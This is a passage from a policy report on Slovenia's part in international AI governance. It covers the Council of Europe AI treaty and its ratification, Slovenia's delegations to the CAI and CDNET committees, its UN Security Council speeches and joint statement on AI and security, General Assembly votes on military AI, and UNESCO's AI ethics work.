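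The negotiators defend the treaty mainly by pointing to its reach. Mario Hernández Ramos, a Spanish law professor who sat on the Bureau during the talks and later chaired the CAI, argues in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* that the treaty's openness to countries such as Canada, Japan and the United States can make its principles a standard well beyond Europe. He also points to HUDERIA, a method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the committee developed to help states apply the treaty. HUDERIA is not binding, so it can't close a gap that a government prefers to leave open.

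The defence is partly convincing, because a stricter treaty that only European states signed would have added little to the AI Act. But the critics are right that the treaty is flexible in areas where the pressure to misuse AI is likely to be strong. The compromise on companies matters less in Slovenia than elsewhere, because the EU has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the AI Act. The security exemption does matter there, because the AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, so Slovenia has to rely on its own laws and its older human rights obligations in that area.

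### Is Slovenia bound?

Neither Slovenia nor any other EU member state has signed or ratified the Framework Convention on its own. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026. They were 15 Council of Europe member states, five non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU, which was the only signatory to have ratified.

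The EU took more than a year and a half to ratify the treaty after signing it. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). The member states approved the treaty on 21 April, and the EU ratified it in Chișinău on 15 May.

The April decision, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), answers most of the legal question. It gives the Union exclusive competence and concludes that "only the Union should become a party". Slovenia will therefore not be a party in its own right, and its National Assembly has had nothing to ratify. But under EU law, agreements that the EU concludes also bind its member states, so once the treaty is in force, Slovenia will have to comply with it, mainly by applying the AI Act.

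The treaty allows Slovenia to sign separately, because it is open to every member state of the Council of Europe. EU law currently does not, but one possible way around this depends on an argument about votes.

The parties will meet in a conference that can interpret the treaty and propose amendments. The EU wants 27 votes in it, one for each member state. The conference has to adopt its rules by consensus, so other parties could refuse, and they would have reason to, since the EU would have more votes than all 20 other signatories combined. If the EU doesn't get the 27 votes, the Commission should propose that the member states be allowed to join alongside it, a fallback France has insisted on. Slovenia would then have its own seat and vote, within limits set by the EU's competence.

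If the EU gets the 27 votes, the Commission will cast them after coordinating with the member states. Each state may send one representative as part of the EU delegation. A Slovenian could therefore attend the conference, but not vote against the common position.

None of this has begun, because the treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. An EU ratification would count as one, not 27, and would not count towards the three because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. On the October figures, the treaty still needed four ratifications, including three by member states. If the last of these came in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

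Some websites misreport the treaty's status. According to an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), the treaty would enter into force on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by countries including the United Kingdom, France and Norway. The register shows no ratification by any of the three, and France has not signed separately.

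### Slovenia in the successor committee

Slovenia's formal standing in Strasbourg has fallen since 2022. The new Bureau that the CAI elected in September 2024 included no Slovenians. Slovenia followed the committee's last meeting, in November 2025, online. The CDNET then took over. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2026) for the CDNET's first meeting, in April 2026, again includes two Slovenians, one of whom took part online.

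| Meeting | Slovenia's delegates | Slovenian office |
|---|---|---|
| CAHAI, November 2019 | Gregor Strojin and Andrej Omerzel, both from the Ministry of Justice | Chair |
| CAI, April 2022 | Gregor Strojin, Supreme Court; Irena Vogrinčič, Ministry of Justice; Samo Zorc, Government Office for Digital Transformation | Vice-chair |
| CDNET, April 2026 | Polona Pičman Štefančič, Ministry of Digital Transformation; Irena Vogrinčič Puc, Ministry of Justice (online) | None |

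The CDNET chose Hernández Ramos as chair and Schneider as vice-chair, with seven other Bureau members, according to the Council of Europe's draft report of the meeting. It also appointed rapporteurs on gender equality and youth, and representatives to six other Council of Europe committees. None of the people chosen was Slovenian. Slovenia's small size does not explain this, because Andorra had a member on the CAI's last Bureau, and Georgia's delegate took two of the CDNET's representative posts. Switzerland, in contrast, has kept Schneider in a senior post since he first became chair.

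The draft report attributes updates on the treaty to North Macedonia, Moldova, Canada, Israel and the EU, but attributes nothing to Slovenia. Slovenia had no signature or ratification to announce, so its silence on the treaty is not surprising. It may have spoken on other items.

A small delegation could still influence some of the CDNET's work. The committee is developing HUDERIA further, with guidance on who is responsible for what in an AI project and on how public bodies should buy AI systems. It has set up online working groups, which take few resources to join, on procurement and on how HUDERIA fits with other tools. It is also studying new risks, from AI companions to neurotechnology, and has not yet decided how far its remit extends beyond AI. The committee also admitted IRCAI as an observer, so a Ljubljana institution can follow the discussions even when the ministries are absent.

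The Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* lists the next full meeting after October's for 6 to 8 April 2027. The digital ministry no longer exists, so the interior ministry will have to decide who represents Slovenia on digital policy there.

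## The United Nations: statements on AI, security and ethics

Slovenia had more freedom to speak for itself on the UN Security Council than in the Council of Europe, where the European Commission took over the treaty negotiations in late 2022. Each Security Council member speaks and votes in its own name. During its two-year term, Slovenia gave four main speeches on AI or on science more broadly. On the last day of the term, it published a joint statement on AI with three other members.

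### What a member without a veto can do

An elected member of the Security Council can put a subject on the agenda. The presidency passes to a new member each month, in English alphabetical order, and the president normally picks one or two themes. Slovenia presided in September 2024 and December 2025 but did not convene a formal meeting on AI in either month. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, count three such meetings by the end of 2025, convened by Britain in 2023, the United States in 2024 and South Korea in 2025. Slovenia was also not among the six countries that a United Nations transcript lists as organisers or co-sponsors of the Arria-formula meeting in April 2025.

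A country that convenes a meeting can later claim some credit for it. In the Permanent Mission of Greece to the UN's *Statement of Greece at UNSC 10005th meeting on AI IPS* (2025), Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis described South Korea's September debate as building on the April meeting that Greece had co-organised, but Slovenia could not make a similar claim.

A member can also gather support for a text. A presidential statement, which the president reads out on behalf of the Council, needs the agreement of all fifteen members, so any member, elected or permanent, can block it. A joint statement is much easier to achieve because only the members who sign it have to agree, but it is not a Council document and the other members can ignore it.

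### Four speeches in two years

Slovenia's ambassador, Samuel Žbogar, gave the first speech in October 2024, at a briefing Switzerland convened on how scientific developments might affect peace and security. He treated AI as one technology among several, mentioning its military use alongside drones and cyber warfare, and said the effects were visible every day in the Middle East and Ukraine.

Žbogar wanted an international framework with at least two parts. States would agree that international law applies to new technology, particularly human rights law and humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight. They would also set norms, rules and principles for developing and using the technology. He also thought the UN could use the technology. Satellite images, AI and quantum computing could together identify climate and environmental pressures behind a conflict, and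 data analysis could reveal patterns of sexual violence and help peacekeepers protect women and girls.

The Council also issued a presidential statement committing itself to consider scientific advances more systematically, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Switzerland led this work, but Slovenia had a part in it. Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Switzerland held consecutive presidencies from August to October 2024. Sierra Leone's representative later told the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024) that the three had together called on the Council to act early and seek advice from experts and universities. Few foreign delegates have credited Slovenia so directly, although the commitment covered science as a whole.

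That later meeting, on 19 December 2024, was about AI itself, and US Secretary of State Antony Blinken presided. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Council there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk. Slovenia's representative, Blokar Drobič, instead repeated Secretary-General António Guterres's view that AI was both the greatest opportunity and an existential threat. Most of her examples were more immediate: cyber operations, disinformation, terrorist propaganda and the spread of autonomous weapons.

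Her strongest example was Gaza, where she cited reports that AI was helping to identify targets, particularly in densely populated residential areas, with significant civilian casualties. She did not name Israel. Her request was more modest than Žbogar's. She wanted the Council to hold briefings on AI and respond to its risks within existing mandates, meaning the tasks it has already given to peacekeeping missions and other bodies. This would complement the General Assembly's work.

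At the Arria-formula meeting on 4 April 2025, Slovenia added AI's consumption of energy and fresh water to its concerns. It also warned about surveillance and prediction with "dual-use" AI, which has both civilian and military applications. It was blunter about the law than before, arguing that the use of AI in current conflicts was resulting in disproportionate force in violation of humanitarian law.

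Some of the Council's committees already had to review certain threats periodically and look for ways to counter them, and Slovenia also suggested that the whole Council could do something similar for AI. It was ready to consider Council action too, including formal recognition that AI, particularly in weapons systems, must comply with international law.

President Nataša Pirc Musar gave the last and most personal of the speeches on 24 September 2025. A former data protection lawyer, she argued that AI was not artificial, because its knowledge came from people, and not intelligent, because it "hallucinates all the time". The second claim overstates how often AI systems make things up, but her worry about weapons doesn't depend on constant errors. She also pointed out that soldiers may come to regret what they have done, while an armed drone has no conscience to appeal to.

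Citing an unnamed expert, she warned that AI weapons could make it easier for countries to enter conflicts and let armies deflect responsibility for their decisions. Governments might also censor civilian AI research or co-opt it for weapons. But AI could also help peace operations with translation, field reports and logistics, and help predict displacement and food shortages.

President Nataša Pirc Musar asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on AI developments that affect peace and security. She also wanted the Council to discuss AI's risks to civilians, humanitarian aid and UN staff. The prepared text (President of the Republic of Slovenia, 2025) ends with the principle that a human being stands behind every algorithm and remains responsible for it. In the delivered version, Slovenia's *Statement by H.E. Ms. Nataša Pirc Musar*, she also responded to one of the expert briefers,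 arguing that nobody can supervise AI systems without transparent algorithms.

| Speech | Conflicts named | Peaceful uses of AI | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Middle East, Ukraine | Finding causes of conflict, planning missions, protecting women and girls | An international framework of law and norms |
| 19 December 2024 | Gaza | Conflict prevention and peacebuilding | Briefings on AI and attention to it within existing mandates |
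| 4 April 2025 | None | None in detail | Periodic review, and recognition that international law applies |
| 24 September 2025 | Gaza, Sudan, Ukraine | Translation, field reports, logistics, predicting displacement | Regular briefings by the Secretary-General and a place on the agenda |

Humanitarian law and human rights law appear in all four speeches. Human control is less prominent. Guterres told the December meeting that humans must always keep control of decisions, and he wanted new prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026. Slovenia's speakers did not ask the Council for a ban, and they talked more about oversight and accountability, which concern who is responsible for a decision rather than who makes it.

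Slovenia first asked for a worldwide framework and later for narrower procedures that the UN Security Council could adopt by itself. The later requests were more realistic, but the Council could hold regular briefings without changing how any army uses AI. France also wanted the Council to consider AI in its peacekeeping work, and Slovenia, in its own account of the September debate, describes itself as joining existing calls for regular reports.

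### The case against a Council role

Russia has made the clearest case against this approach. Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, argued in December 2024 that the Security Council was the wrong place to address AI because the subject concerned the whole world. He preferred to leave military questions to specialised bodies with wider participation, such as the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva. He thought it was too early, even there, to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI.

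He had a point about representation. The Council has only fifteen members, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, can each veto its decisions, so it would be a poor place to write general rules for AI. But by then Slovenia was mostly asking the Council to consider how AI affects its own work. The Council has good reason to do this whichever body writes the general rules, because it decides what its peacekeeping missions do and whom it sanctions.

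China was less hostile to UN involvement. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and objected mostly to small groups of countries imposing their rules on others.

The United States changed its position more. Under President Biden, it convened the December 2024 meeting and sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI. Bruun and colleagues report that by the September 2025 debate, the Trump administration was rejecting centralised control and global governance of AI, arguing that they would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments. A statement by the whole Security Council would have required both the United States and Russia to agree.

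### The joint statement of 31 December 2025

Although Slovenia held the presidency that December, it chose to issue the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security* with only Denmark, France and Greece. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, credits Slovenia with initiating the statement.

The statement recognises that AI could transform work on peace and security, and that irresponsible use carries significant risks. It describes AI as an "enabler" of cyber, information and other threats. It stresses that the use of AI must comply with international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, to prevent instability and unintended harm. The four members recall the Council's primary responsibility for peace and security and commit to keeping AI's implications for them under consideration. They also urge UN members and others to work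 together to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks".

The statement is close to what Slovenia had been arguing since 2024, but its requests are modest. According to Stimson, it takes no direct position on how to govern AI. Stimson's account also doesn't mention regular briefings by the Secretary-General, which Pirc Musar had requested three months earlier.

Stimson considers the vagueness useful because it lets interested members monitor the security effects of AI without first settling whether the Council has any role in governing it. Stimson thinks the cautious wording reflects a real division among UN members on that question, but leaves open whether this cautious approach can keep pace with the technology. The argument for ambiguity is reasonable, but it would be stronger if some of the members who doubt the Council's role had supported the text.

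The signatories were the four EU member states then on the Council. Russian and American opposition probably explains why the statement did not come from the Council as a whole, but not why so few other members signed. South Korea and Britain had convened meetings on AI, and Sierra Leone had worked with Slovenia on science. None of the three signed, and the signatories have given no public reason. Slovenia may have approached only its EU partners, or run out of time at the end of its term.

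Slovenia's partners needed little persuading. France and Greece had organised the April meeting, and Denmark had joined the *Joint Nordic Statement* (Permanent Mission of Iceland to the UN, 2025) in the September debate. Slovenia deserves credit for turning their shared views into a common text, but there is no evidence that it changed anyone's position.

### What the Council did in 2026

Slovenia left the Council right after the statement was issued, so any follow-up depended on others. Under France's presidency, the Council scheduled a meeting on the risks of AI for 23 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) listed the speakers as Yoshua Bengio, vice-chair of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, OpenAI head Sam Altman, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue. Inviting a scientist from a UN panel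 fits Slovenia's October 2024 request for impartial, evidence-based advice, but Bengio had already briefed the Council at South Korea's debate in 2025.

Greece took over the Security Council presidency in October and made AI one of its priorities, according to iefimerida.gr's *Η Ελλάδα στο τιμόνι του ΣΑ του ΟΗΕ* (2026). Skai.gr's *Γεραπετρίτης* (2026) reports that its foreign minister, Giorgos Gerapetritis, had gone further than the joint statement the month before by calling for a strong international framework and a supervisory body for AI.

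Two of Slovenia's three partners continued to raise the subject, but no known Council decision builds on their statement. Council members could find it hard to agree on even a few words about technology. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported tense talks over the technology language in a presidential statement on terrorism that members were due to adopt on 11 September. In late November the UN Secretary-General was still urging countries to establish AI safety safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

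Pirc Musar also kept raising the subject outside the Council. At the Bled Strategic Forum in August 2026, she brought up the regulation of AI in weapons during a panel with Slovakia's president, Peter Pellegrini. Pellegrini then wanted to speak about it at the General Assembly, according to Teraz.sk's *Prezident SR chce na VZ OSN hovoriť o regulácii AI v zbrojárstve* (2026). This is a small but unusually direct example of a foreign leader taking up a Slovenian concern.

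Slovenia's new government has a different emphasis. At an EU summit in Dublin in November, Prime Minister Janez Janša argued for "reasonable" regulation that would let Europe keep its competitive advantages, according to the Siol article *Slovenija po Janševih besedah za razumno regulacijo umetne inteligence*. He was talking about European rules rather than weapons, so his remarks do not contradict the president or signal a new Slovenian policy at the UN.

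### Slovenia's record in the General Assembly and Geneva

Slovenia's votes and sponsorships show its position more reliably than its speeches do. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on military technology, and Bruun and colleagues report the results for both.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Slovenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/58, on AI in the military domain | 167 | 5: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 5: Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia | Co-sponsor |
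| 80/57, on lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 7: Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye | Not among the main co-sponsors; did not oppose or abstain |

The first resolution, sponsored by South Korea and the Netherlands, arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026. Slovenia was one of 66 additional co-sponsors, so its support is clear but not unusual. The second resolution called on states to finish the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". Slovenia must have either voted for it or missed the vote.

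Slovenia's position in Geneva makes a vote in favour much more likely. The expert group there, which works under a treaty on conventional weapons, has discussed autonomous weapons for years. Many states favour banning those that cannot comply with humanitarian law and restricting the rest. Others, including the United States, question the need for new rules, and the group can agree only by consensus. In September 2025 Slovenia and 41 other states said in a joint statement, delivered by Brazil, that they were ready to move towards negotiations on a new agreement, but did not specify whether it should be legally binding. Slovenia was willing to go further in Geneva than in its Security Council speeches, which mostly concerned compliance with existing law.

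In August 2025, the General Assembly agreed the terms for the UN's main new AI bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members assess evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, while the Dialogue brings governments and others together to discuss policy. Slovenia had praised the progress on both that April, and wanted states to bring the conclusions of national and regional AI initiatives to the UN. The Assembly adopted the terms without a vote, so Slovenia's support does not distinguish it from other members. Both bodies deal only with civilian uses of AI, so they can't replace the discussion Slovenia wanted in the Council.

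Slovenia began a three-year term on the UN Human Rights Council in January 2026. South Korea has put forward a resolution there on digital technologies and human rights every two years since 2019. If South Korea keeps to this schedule, Slovenia will be able to vote on the next one in 2027.

### AI ethics at UNESCO

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It calls on governments to protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and says that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance or be given life-and-death decisions. UNESCO also developed methods for assessing a country's readiness to apply the Recommendation and the ethical effects of a particular AI system. The Recommendation's influence depends on governments and companies choosing to use it.

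Slovenia was one of the 193 member states that adopted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. It held the presidency of the Council of the EU at the time and may have helped coordinate European positions, but this is not evidence that it shaped the wording. Its more visible contributions were IRCAI, the UNESCO-backed centre in Ljubljana, and hosting UNESCO's second Global Forum on the Ethics of AI near Kranj on 5 and 6 February 2024.

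The Government of Slovenia reported that its delegation had presented the forum with UNESCO at GPAI's New Delhi summit two months earlier. The presentation was a modest, practical example of the "link" between AI initiatives that Koritnik had offered in 2020.

The forum had two main results. UNESCO launched an online observatory that collects countries' readiness assessments and other material on AI ethics. Eight companies and industry bodies, including Microsoft, Lenovo and Mastercard, also agreed with UNESCO to apply the Recommendation's principles when designing and using AI. These were mainly UNESCO's achievements, though Slovenia provided the venue and some of the publicity. The agreement extended the Recommendation beyond governments, but UNESCO cannot penalise a company that breaks its promise.
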